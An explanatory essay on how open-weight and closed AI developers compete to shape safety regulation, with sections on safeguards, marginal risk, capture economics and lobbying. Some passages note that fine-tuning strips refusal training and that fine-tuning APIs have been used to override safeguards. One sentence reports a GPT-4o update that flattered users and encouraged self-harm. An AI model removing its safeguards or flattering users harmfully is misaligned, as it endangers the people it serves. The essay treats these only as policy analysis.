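# How open-weight and closed AI developers compete to shape safety rules

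## Open and closed models, and how to measure a safety floor

AI companies release large models in two main ways. Some keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it, while others publish it as a file that anyone can download and run. Governments are writing safety rules for the most capable models, and the same rule can be easy for one group to follow and impossible for the other, because a developer can't recall a model that others have already downloaded. So the two groups lobby for different laws and look for different allies. Whether their rivalry leaves the public better or worse protected is a political question, but the answer depends on some technical facts about what a developer gives up when it publishes a model.

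### What a developer publishes

A model's weights are a very long list of numbers that hold what it has learned. Training sets these numbers, at great expense. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines weights as the parameters that fix a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and grants or sells access, usually through an API, an interface that passes a customer's requests to the developer's servers.

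Someone who has the weights can run the model offline on their own hardware, without sending data to anybody. They can also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a new and much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning might adapt a model to a hospital's records or make it stop refusing to help with crimes. Running even a large model no longer takes a data centre. Meta advertises that its 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open fits on two desktop computers. Because retraining a large model is harder than running it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of the largest models to come mostly from well-resourced groups. They add that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and upload the result for everybody else.

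Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is open-weight, and had more than three million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. If it had shown the same faults, OpenAI could have stopped offering it and published a better version, but every existing copy would have kept working.

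There are many arrangements between a paid API and a fully published model. A developer can let customers fine-tune through the API without seeing the weights, give the weights only to vetted researchers, or publish them under a restrictive licence. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open, as Lambert (2026) summarises it in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, requires products to display the words "Built with Muse", limits acceptable uses, and requires companies that earn more than $20 million a month to make a separate agreement with Meta. Mistral, the French developer, uses an adapted form of the permissive MIT software licence for its Large 4 model; according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the model is free until the user starts selling model hosting. Meta's small Muse Glimmer has fewer restrictions still. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reports that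 Meta released its weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Some developers also publish the training data and code, which is closer to what "open source" has traditionally meant, although most models called open source are only open-weight.

Licences matter much more to companies with lawyers than to anyone planning harm. Lambert expects many users to ignore Meta's terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations, and Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's earlier models were used for Chinese military purposes that their licence forbade. For safety, then, the important point on the range is where outsiders get the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws the line in the same place, describing it as the point after which release is irreversible.

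### Which safeguards survive publication

Some protections work only while the developer controls users' access to the model. Others are applied before release or built into the weights. These carry over to every copy, though they don't always last long.

| Safeguard | While the developer keeps the weights | After it publishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of use | The developer can inspect requests for signs of abuse | The developer sees nothing by default; hosting companies may see their own customers |
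| Identity checks and account bans | The developer can refuse or remove a user | Hosts and download sites can refuse a user, but copies circulate without them |
| Filters on requests and answers | They run on the developer's servers | Anyone running the model can switch them off |
| Withdrawal | The developer can stop serving the model | Existing copies keep working |
| Updates | They reach every user at once | They reach only those who install them |
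| Training the model to refuse | Clever prompts sometimes defeat it | It stays in the weights until someone trains it away |
| Filtering the training data | Effective for some kinds of knowledge | Equally effective, and hard to reverse |
| Testing before release | Can examine the system as sold | Must also examine modified versions |
| Documentation | Available if the developer writes it | The same |

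Refusal training is the weak safeguard in the table. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid state-of-the-art unlearning, a technique meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Users can also break these safeguards by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless data erodes them.

Filtering the training data looks more robust, because nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never acquired. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1% as much computing as training the model and made it much less knowledgeable about biological threats, but also discarded many harmless documents. Another team's filter did little when applied to gpt-oss, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user pastes into the prompt. It is also unclear how far filtering can help with hacking, because attackers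 and defenders need much the same knowledge. This is a problem in 2026, when developers are selling coding and security skills as a main attraction of their models.

If lawmakers write a rule around the first five rows of the table, they will have a rule that mostly suits closed models. An open-weight developer could comply only in part, unless it stopped publishing its model weights.

### Scrutiny against control

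The safety case for open weights is that outsiders can check them. An auditor who has the weights can examine a model's internals, retrain it, attack it with the tools a real attacker would use, and compare what it does with what its developer promised. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that closed developers regularly retire old models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that relied on them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) advises researchers to use an open-weight model wherever they can.

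Defenders also gain, because a security team can adapt an open-weight model and run it inside its own network without depending on a few suppliers. They may not lose much quality by doing so. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared open-weight and closed models on work that includes writing rules for detecting attacks. The best open-weight and best closed models scored within 0.04 of each other on every measure, on a scale where 1.00 was the top score, though the typical closed model did better than the typical open-weight one on most measures.

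*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) set out the original argument for caution about open release, and its core has held up. Openness makes ordinary software safer because many people find flaws, which are then patched. Flaws in a large model take more work to find and are seldom simple to fix, and a malicious user has good reason to keep the faulty version. Seger and colleagues expected openness to increasingly favour attackers over defenders as models improved. They proposed seeking its benefits through staged release and structured access for researchers and auditors instead.

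Access granted by a closed developer is probably a decent substitute for open weights in a planned audit. But the developer can also refuse access, and a large part of what open-weight advocates are defending is the chance for uninvited outsiders to make unplanned discoveries. Kapoor and colleagues concede that publishing weights only makes such scrutiny possible, and that some research also needs the training data. Closed models don't guarantee control either, since customers have used fine-tuning APIs to override safeguards on models whose weights were never released.

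### Marginal risk

Both sides could agree with nearly all of that and still disagree about whether to publish a particular model. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues proposed assessing an open model's *marginal risk*, which is how much it adds to the danger from misuse beyond what closed models and existing tools such as web search already allow. The debate has been organised around that question since. For example, publishing a model that can provide information about a poison adds little risk if equally good information is available in any library. They examined seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, bioweapons, disinformation and scams, and found that most earlier studies had never made this comparison. That lack of evidence did not show that the marginal risk was low, although they thought it was in some areas.

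The question has since become harder in two ways. The first difficulty is deciding which version of the model to measure. Tse and colleagues want developers to test the worst version that a capable attacker could produce by fine-tuning, and they want a lower danger threshold for an open-weight model than for a closed one of the same ability. Their advice is more credible because Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, co-wrote it, and the rule would restrict Z.AI's releases more than those of its closed competitors.

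The other difficulty is deciding what to compare a new release with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares it with existing models and technologies, and warns that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that open-weight models already available from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Compared with those models, gpt-oss added almost nothing, but it then became part of the baseline for later releases. If every release adds two percentage points to an attacker's chance of success and each developer compares its model only with the previous one, ten releases add twenty points even though each was judged to add little risk.

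Both sides can be right, because one is judging a single release and the other is judging a policy of releasing models. A law governs the whole series of releases, so the second judgment is more relevant to legislators, but it doesn't follow that a law should stop the releases. Tse and colleagues also consider society's capacity to absorb harm, which open models can strengthen by equipping defenders. They would apply the heaviest testing and outside audits to an open-weight release that surpasses the best closed models, and light measures to one far behind. Most open-weight releases fall in between, months behind the closed frontier. Developers and regulators now have to judge how much risk a model adds after a determined attacker has modified it, counting the releases before it, and whether defences are improving fast enough to keep up.

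### Who publishes what

Few large developers belong wholly to one camp. Meta announced both a closed model series and an open-weight model within a week in October 2026. On the 12th, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presented the company's most capable series, available through an API and to subscribers. Three days later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with downloadable weights and extra safety training to prepare it for use without the company's filters. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta wants to keep the stronger model proprietary, and that Alexandr Wang of Meta cited security and performance.

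OpenAI leans further towards closed models. It published the gpt-oss family in August 2025, as Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) records, but it sells its GPT-6 models through its own products and API. GPT-6 Astra shows why that choice matters. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed it as the company's first model able, with the right tools, to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI said this level of capability required stronger safeguards.

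Google offers both its closed Gemini models and the Gemma line, which Kapoor and colleagues classed as open in 2024. Nvidia has published weights under the Nemotron name, but it earns its money mainly from chips, so it profits when other companies run models, regardless of who made them. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is the clearest example of a closed developer.

Mistral publishes the weights of its flagship model after a preview period. It offered Large 4 through a preview API on 6 October 2026 and posted the weights on 29 October, after what it describes as feedback from early customers. The main Chinese laboratories are the strongest open-weight developers: Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.AI (GLM). Lambert reckons that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would outrank the best Western one. The Chinese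 laboratories also release models in stages. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, citing the risk of misuse, then widened access through an API, and posted the weights last.

"Open" and "closed" are therefore more reliable labels for a model at a given date than for a company. A firm with *mixed release*, which publishes the weights of some models and withholds those of others, can have reason to support a rule for one product and oppose it for another.

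### Three measures of a safety floor

A safety floor is the least that developers must do for safety. A law's strength depends on at least three separate things: which models it covers, how much it requires (its stringency), and what happens to a developer that does not comply.

Suppose a rule requires any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that make up training, to test the model before release for its ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to publish the results. A company that fails to do so can be fined up to $1 million. Ten companies have such models, six closed and four open-weight.

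If a legislator now exempts open-weight models, the wording of the testing requirement stays the same, but coverage falls from ten companies to six. It could fall further, because a closed developer can avoid the requirement by publishing its weights.

Suppose instead that the legislator keeps all ten and requires testers to fine-tune each model first, to see what it can do without its refusals. This makes the rule stricter, mostly where that is useful, because outsiders can fine-tune the four open-weight models in the same way. A different amendment might require every developer to be able to shut down all copies of its model. The six closed companies could meet this stricter-looking rule with controls they already have, but the other four could not meet it at all. It would in effect ban publishing model weights above the threshold, and some developers might respond by training just below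 10²⁶ operations, where no tests would be required. Foreign developers beyond the law's reach could keep publishing to anyone with an internet connection.

Weak enforcement can make the rest of a safety floor ineffective. If a model cost $500 million to train and no agency may inspect its safety tests, a $1 million fine is a small fee for skipping them. The same requirement becomes a serious constraint if an inspector can repeat the tests and block the release.

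A single amendment often moves the three measures in opposite directions, and no formula combines them. If an amendment extends a bill to four more companies but removes its inspector, it may raise or lower the floor. The practical way to judge is to compare which dangerous models would reach the public untested under each version. Voluntary practices don't count towards the floor, however valuable they are. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 went beyond what the invented rule required, and Z.AI could drop the practice for its next model without breaking that rule.

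## How a release strategy becomes a policy interest

A safety rule can cost a developer money before or after a release, or by preventing the release. Testing before release costs open-weight and closed developers roughly the same. Specialists must design and run the tests and try to break the model, and their work costs the same however few customers the model has. Because the cost is fixed, it is a heavier burden on developers with less revenue. A $20 million testing bill would be 1% of revenue for a company with $2 billion in sales and 20% for one with $100 million. Open-weight developers often earn little directly from models they give away, although Meta and Alibaba can pay for testing out of their other businesses.

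Duties that continue after release divide the two groups much more sharply. A closed developer can monitor for misuse with some extra staff and software, but an open-weight developer cannot monitor every downloaded copy on any budget, so it could comply only by not publishing its weights.

That duty then costs the developer everything it would have earned from the release, such as fees for hosting and support. Regulation can also cost a closed developer sales, but usually for a limited time. If an agency delays its model by three months, the developer loses three months' revenue and then starts selling. It may also gain the customers of an open-weight rival that had to withdraw, so a company can find itself lobbying for a rule that costs it money.

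### Why a company might want regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought this was the normal case. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) says that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Stigler listed four things that industries seek from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitutes or help complements, and price-fixing. Control over entry is often better than cash, because new entrants would claim a share of the cash. Butter producers, for example, want to suppress margarine, a substitute, and encourage bread, a complement. Open-weight models are likewise substitutes for a closed developer's models. Stigler's argument became known as capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*,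 point out that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

Stigler's main case was trucking. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. He compared weight limits across the states and found they were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railways specialised in long hauls that trucks could not yet match, and where the roads were better. These factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Heavy trucks damage poor roads, so even in Stigler's data, public concern for the roads seems to have shaped the rules alongside private interests.

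A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists the words "as a rule" as Stigler's most obvious overclaim. Stigler also described limits on what an industry can get. For instance, politicians tend to favour small firms. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory further, takes a less absolute view. One of his examples, in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), is the American requirement that drug companies prove new drugs safe and effective. The rule may do good on balance, even though large drug companies bear its cost far more easily than small ones. Similarly, a safety rule can be worth having even if a closed developer profits from it.

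Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out how the profit arises. If a rule makes production more expensive for a large company's rivals, they produce less, the market price goes up, and the large company sells at the higher price. It does not need to drive anyone out of business, or to lose money first as it would in a price war. They note that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the company that wanted it almost nothing. If the rule leaves demand unchanged, it is sure to pay when

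ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εs)

where ΔMC is the rise in rivals' cost of producing one more unit, ΔAC is the rise in the large company's own average cost, σ is its market share, ε measures how strongly customers cut back when the price rises, and εs measures how strongly rivals expand when it does. Take a company with half the market, ε of 1 and εs of 2. The right-hand side equals 2, so the company gains if the rule raises its rivals' marginal cost by more than twice as much as its own average cost.

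Pre-release testing fits this mechanism badly. Testing costs the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion, so it doesn't change what a rival spends on serving one more user or give the rival a reason to raise its price. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional literature had concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost helps a large competitor mainly by causing other firms to leave the market or never enter it, and this is how a large AI developer would mostly profit from safety rules.

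### A worked example

In this example, one closed and one open-weight developer each release one frontier model a year. Testing a model costs $20 million, and monitoring its use costs $10 million a year. The open-weight developer makes $60 million a year from its release. If the open-weight developer left the market, the closed developer would gain $100 million a year from customers who switched. All these numbers are invented, and the table leaves out any benefit from safer models.

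| Version of the rule | Closed developer, per year | Open-weight developer, per year | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring, no exemption | Pays $30m, gains $100m: **+$70m** | Cannot monitor, stops publishing: **−$60m** | The closed developer |
| Testing and monitoring, open-weight exemption | Pays $30m, rival stays: **−$30m** | Pays nothing: **$0** | Neither directly, though the exemption burdens only the closed developer |
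| Testing for both, no monitoring | Pays $20m, rival stays: **−$20m** | Pays $20m, keeps $40m: **−$20m** | Neither |

If both developers cared only about money, the closed developer would support the rule without an exemption and the open-weight developer would oppose it. Adding the exemption would turn the closed developer against the rule, even though its own duties would stay the same. The open-weight developer would then be indifferent or mildly in favour, since the rule would burden only its competitor. Both would oppose the version that requires only testing.

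The results depend on a few assumptions. The closed developer spends $30 million to win $100 million, so backing the full rule benefits it on average if the chance of its rival's exit is above 30%. Its position on the testing-only version can also change. If the open-weight developer made only $15 million a year from its release, a $20 million testing bill would push it out, and the closed developer would gain $80 million. The open-weight developer might also stay in business by closing its model and selling access, which would leave the closed developer with a competitor and much less than the $100 million gain. And if the rival is a foreign company that ignores the rule and keeps publishing, the closed developer spends $30 million and gains nothing, unless it can also persuade the government to restrict foreign models.

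Safety benefits can change the result even if developers' commercial motives stay the same. Suppose the closed developer believes that an accident with any company's model would bring lawsuits and panic to the whole industry, and that universal testing would save it $25 million a year in expected losses. It now gains $5 million from the testing-only rule, so it has a reason to support the rule even though its rival stays in the market.

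### Who pays for the lobbying

The example has only one closed developer, which gets the entire gain from a favourable law. Usually several companies would share the gain, and each would be tempted to let the others do the lobbying. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it because everyone in the group benefits whether or not they contributed. In his dictionary entry *collective action* (2008), Olson works through the effect of group size. A member who acts alone for the common good gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten, and a millionth in a group of a million.

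If two closed developers split the $100 million equally and each still pays $30 million to comply, each would clear $20 million and would willingly fund a $6 million lobbying campaign alone. With three developers, each would clear about $3.3 million. None would pay for the campaign alone, but they could share the cost and come out slightly ahead. With four, each would lose $5 million and oppose the rule.

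Large groups can organise too, if they have what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributed. American farm organisations, for example, got most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates that farmers received from cooperatives. Without these incentives, the work tends to fall to the member with the most at stake, and the rest benefit without contributing. This matters for open-weight models because their users are numerous and scattered. A start-up or university laboratory that relies on free models has little reason to spend a year lobbying for them, while a company that profits from nearly all of their use has a much stronger reason to do so.

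The general public is the group most exposed to a dangerous model and the worst placed to organise. Olson observed that no major country has a consumer organisation to which most consumers belong. When no member of the public has enough at stake to pay for lobbying, the money has to come from someone with another motive.

### Who gains when models are free

Many of the companies that defend open weights do not make their money from models. Spolsky (2002), in *Strategy Letter V*, explained why companies pay for software they give away. Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises, so a company wants its complements to be as cheap as possible. IBM spent millions on free software while it was becoming a consulting company. Spolsky argued that it did so because customers who spend less on software have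 more need for consultants and more money to pay them.

Chips and models are complements in this sense. A hospital with $1 million to spend might pay $600,000 in fees to a closed developer, which passes only part of that on to chipmakers. If the hospital downloads a free model, it can spend nearly the whole $1 million on computing. Nvidia (2026) told shareholders in its annual review that demand for AI infrastructure grows as developers build on open models. In a securities filing that May, Nvidia wrote that demand for open-source models "promotes use of our products worldwide", and that restrictions on supporting applications built on Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen could materially affect its business. The same filing listed a reduced "number of new entrants and customers" among the possible effects of AI rules. An established developer might therefore welcome a barrier to entry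 that takes customers away from its chip supplier.

Nvidia has also begun spending on open models itself. Liang (2026), in *Nvidia bets on open models to lift GPU usage*, reports that it spent $6 billion to license the technology of Poolside, an AI company, and hire about 100 of its engineers. But Nvidia's interest in open models has limits. In its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* for the 2026 fiscal year, Nvidia warned that open models could reduce demand for its products if people run them on competitors' hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic are also Nvidia customers, so it has little reason to want closed developers to fail and does best when many open and closed developers are buying chips.

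Cloud companies rent out computing, so they gain from open models for much the same reason as chipmakers. Rickard's *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era* used Spolsky's idea to explain much of the cloud business in 2021. Some specialised hosts have more at stake. Baseten, DeepInfra, Fireworks AI and Together AI run models for customers, and Nvidia says that such hosts cut their AI costs by up to ten times with open models on its Blackwell chips. If developers stopped publishing weights, these companies would lose a large part of what they sell. The biggest cloud companies have divided interests. Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI, yet SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* reports that it backed a letter on Nvidia's website against banning open models.

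An investor's policy interest depends on its portfolio. A start-up that pays $4 million a year for access to a closed model, and could run an open one for $1 million, would add $3 million to its annual profits by switching. A fund that owns fifty such start-ups has a strong interest in open models, while a fund whose largest holding is a closed developer has the opposite interest. Nvidia also invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds in its 2026 fiscal year, including model developers that buy its products.

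### Why belief and interest point the same way

The people involved may still be sincere. Bruce Yandle had expected companies to resist costly regulation, but in a government job he found that they sometimes feared losing it. In 1983, when he was later executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, he explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support them because they get more customers when bars are closed. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public, and the law passes more easily than it would with only one group's support.

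Both sides of the open-weight debate have their "Baptists and bootleggers", people who support a rule on principle and people who profit from it. Safety campaigners who fear irreversible releases may want the same rule as a closed developer that fears a free competitor, while scientists who need to examine models may want the same exemption as a company selling chips. Often one company, or even one person, has both motives. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that American industry needs open weights for security and safety. The Straits Times' *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) adds that Nvidia may gain financially from a shift towards open models. Either security or chip sales alone would have given Huang reason to say this. On the closed side, critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which it denies.

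Developers' positions on safety rules match their commercial interests too often to be a coincidence. People who think that publishing weights is reckless seldom start companies to publish them. Once people join a company, their work shows them one side of the evidence. Staff at a closed developer read reports of customers trying to misuse the model, while staff at an open-weight developer hear from researchers who built something useful with it. Lobbyists naturally lead with the sound arguments that help their employer. A company whose convictions cost it too much money will shrink and lose most of its influence with legislators.

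Interest isn't a perfect guide to behavior, though. Sun Microsystems sold computers, yet it promoted the Java programming language, which made it easier to replace one brand of computer with another. Spolsky could explain this only by Sun's loathing of Microsoft. He also admitted that Netscape's managers probably had no strategy when they gave away their browser's code. Yandle credited individual reformers in government with making a very great difference to regulation.

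### Telling sincerity from interest

A company's position is evidence about its motives only if sincere and self-interested companies would take that position at different rates. If 90% of each group would support a rule, we can't infer a company's motives from its support. If 60% of sincere companies would support it and only 20% of self-interested ones, support triples the odds that the company is sincere. Nobody knows the true percentages, but three kinds of evidence can make them differ.

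A developer's support for rules that bind the company itself can suggest that it has motives besides money. In the worked example, a closed developer that backs testing without a monitoring duty gives up $20 million and still faces its rival, so money alone would not lead it to that position. Z.AI met a similar test when it co-wrote a risk framework that would be hardest on open releases like its own.

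However, a company's being bound by a rule proves little if the rule hurts its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman note that companies may lobby for costly regulation of their rivals and possibly even of themselves. They cite an industry-wide wage contract that raised costs for large mining firms, but more so for smaller competitors that used more workers per ton. The closed developer in the first row of the table also binds itself, and makes $70 million by doing so. The relevant number is therefore the rule's net cost to its supporter, after subtracting what the supporter gains from the harm to competitors. That cost may be close to zero if the company already does what the rule requires, or if the bill has no chance of passing. A company might also accept a modest rule in the hope of avoiding a harsher one.

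If a company held a position before it had a business interest in it, the position can't be a rationalisation of the profit, unless the company saw the profit coming. This test doesn't help Nvidia much. The Standard's *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump* reports that in May 2025 the company listed restrictions on Chinese open models as a risk to its business for the first time. Huang stepped up his public defence of open weights more than a year later, in July 2026. But officials were discussing restrictions at the time, and people usually defend things that are under threat, so the timing doesn't show bad faith either.

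Changes of position are also hard to interpret. Hyperdimensional's *Llama 3.1 and the path forward* describes a 2024 letter in which Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models were good for both Meta and the world. By October 2026, Meta was keeping its most capable model closed. Perhaps its commercial interest had changed, or perhaps the models had become dangerous enough to change an honest person's mind. Both changes happened during the same two years, so the timing alone doesn't show which one explains the decision. Testing for consistency also favors companies that ignore new evidence, since their positions stay the same.

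Comparing a company's public statements with its private requests helps show what it wants. If a company praises testing in speeches but asks legislators to delete the testing clause, the request shows that it opposes the requirement. Lobbying letters, meeting notes and proposed amendments are the best evidence because they show what the company asked for when it had to choose. Securities filings are also useful, since a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Huang spoke publicly about safety and security, while Nvidia's filings connect open models with sales.

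That contrast is weak evidence of a company's motives. A securities filing has to describe risks to the business, so even a sincere company would write about sales there. Consistent statements prove just as little, because a company that wants a rule purely for profit can ask for it in the same words everywhere. Outsiders see only a fraction of private lobbying, often years later through leaks, lawsuits or freedom-of-information requests. A company can also keep awkward requests off its own record by leaving them to a trade association it helps fund.

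## The alliances and the money behind them

Membership in trade associations matters because an association can make requests that none of its members would want to make under their own names. The two main standing organisations were both founded in 2023. Their founders divide roughly into the closed and open camps, though Meta now belongs to both organisations.

### The standing organisations

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum admits companies that build frontier models, whether or not they publish the weights. Meta was still publishing the weights of its best models when it joined. Most of the Forum's work is technical. It writes guidance on safety frameworks and on testing models for dangerous biological knowledge. It also set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research.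 In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

The Forum seldom campaigns for or against particular bills, but its guidance can influence them. A legislator who wants to require good industry practice will probably start from the industry's own written guidance. The companies that wrote it already follow it, so the law would cost them almost nothing, while a small developer outside the Forum would have to hire people to comply.

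IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than fifty founding members, including the chipmakers AMD and Intel, Hugging Face, Cornell University and the physics laboratory CERN. A year later it had about 140. The Alliance promotes open development, and its projects include tools for evaluating models and a collection of openly licensed training data. It favours what IBM calls "precision regulation", which means rules for particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. These rules would apply mainly to organisations that use a model, such as banks and hospitals, and much less to the company that published it.

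Investors have organised separately, on behalf of start-ups. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policies the number one threat to "Little Tech". Their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, also belongs to the American Innovators Network, launched in 2025, and is a partner of the Chamber of Progress. Both groups lobby against state AI laws, according to the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government. The firm also has ties to large companies. It has invested in at least 142 AI companies, including OpenAI, and Marc Andreessen sits on Meta's board.

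Newer groups promote American open models in particular. Nathan Lambert, the analyst who compared Chinese and Western releases, started the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) in 2025. It seeks money and computing power so that American labs can match the Chinese models. This differs from seeking an open-weight exemption, since a government could fund open models and still require their developers to test them. Nvidia's July 2026 letter against banning open models brought together a looser coalition on that single issue.

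### Federal lobbying

American law requires companies to report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. The table gives these totals in millions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, except Anthropic's, which comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The first-quarter figures come from Tech Oversight, and the second-quarter figures come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One and Tech Oversight campaign against the industry's influence, but the companies reported these amounts themselves.

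| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 16.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Nvidia | 5.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Meta spent more in the first three months of 2026 than Anthropic and OpenAI together spent in all of 2025. But companies that spend less are increasing their spending much faster. Nvidia spent nearly eight times as much in 2025 as in 2024, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's first-quarter spending rose from $360,000 to $1.56 million in a year.

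The trend continued over the summer. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, about the same as in the second. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the previous quarter. POGO seems to count more broadly than Issue One. Its figures imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while those in the table add up to about $4.5 million. The growth rate is therefore more useful here than the total.

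Andreessen Horowitz spends about as much on lobbying as a large AI developer. The Revolving Door Project puts the firm's spending for 2023–2025 at $6.24 million. The American Bazaar reports $950,000 for 2023 and $1.8 million for 2024. Together, these figures imply that the firm spent about $3.5 million in 2025, more than either OpenAI or Anthropic. It spent $660,000 in the first quarter of 2026.

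These totals cover all of a company's lobbying, much of which has nothing to do with frontier safety. According to Axios, Meta's lobbyists worked on children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy, while OpenAI's worked on copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. Anthropic reported lobbying on AI safety standards, but it had a more urgent reason to be in Washington that quarter, because in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company that took its models offline.

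The forms also don't show which side a company took. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists the AI OVERWATCH Act, with the note "matters related to export controls and distillation". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and American companies most often accuse Chinese open-weight developers of it. The filing therefore shows that Anthropic lobbied on an issue that affects its open-weight competitors, but not what it asked for.

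Spending is also a poor guide to access. Meta outspent Andreessen Horowitz by more than seven to one in 2025. Yet Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports, citing current and former aides, that top White House officials regularly call the investment firm before any other outsider when a decision could affect tech companies' AI plans. The firm's Marc Andreessen, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang all sit on a council that advises the president on science and technology. None of them has to report their time on it as lobbying.

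State lobbying does not appear in the federal totals either. Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 53, a California law on large AI developers, and has paid one California firm $360,000 since 2025 to lobby on bills including that one. In Brussels, the whole tech industry spent €151 million on lobbying in 2025, 55% more than in 2021, according to a study cited in *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (Rojas, 2026). Mistral, one of the few European companies with a frontier-scale open-weight model, recently presented officials there with a 22-point plan to speed up AI development.

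### The election groups

AI companies and their investors spent far more on the 2026 elections than on lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations to industry-affiliated groups before the midterms. Much of it went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The Center, which wants tighter limits on election spending, thinks AI donors are copying the cryptocurrency industry. Some AI donors also fund crypto groups. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, gave $47.5 million to the crypto group Fairshake and its affiliates for these elections.

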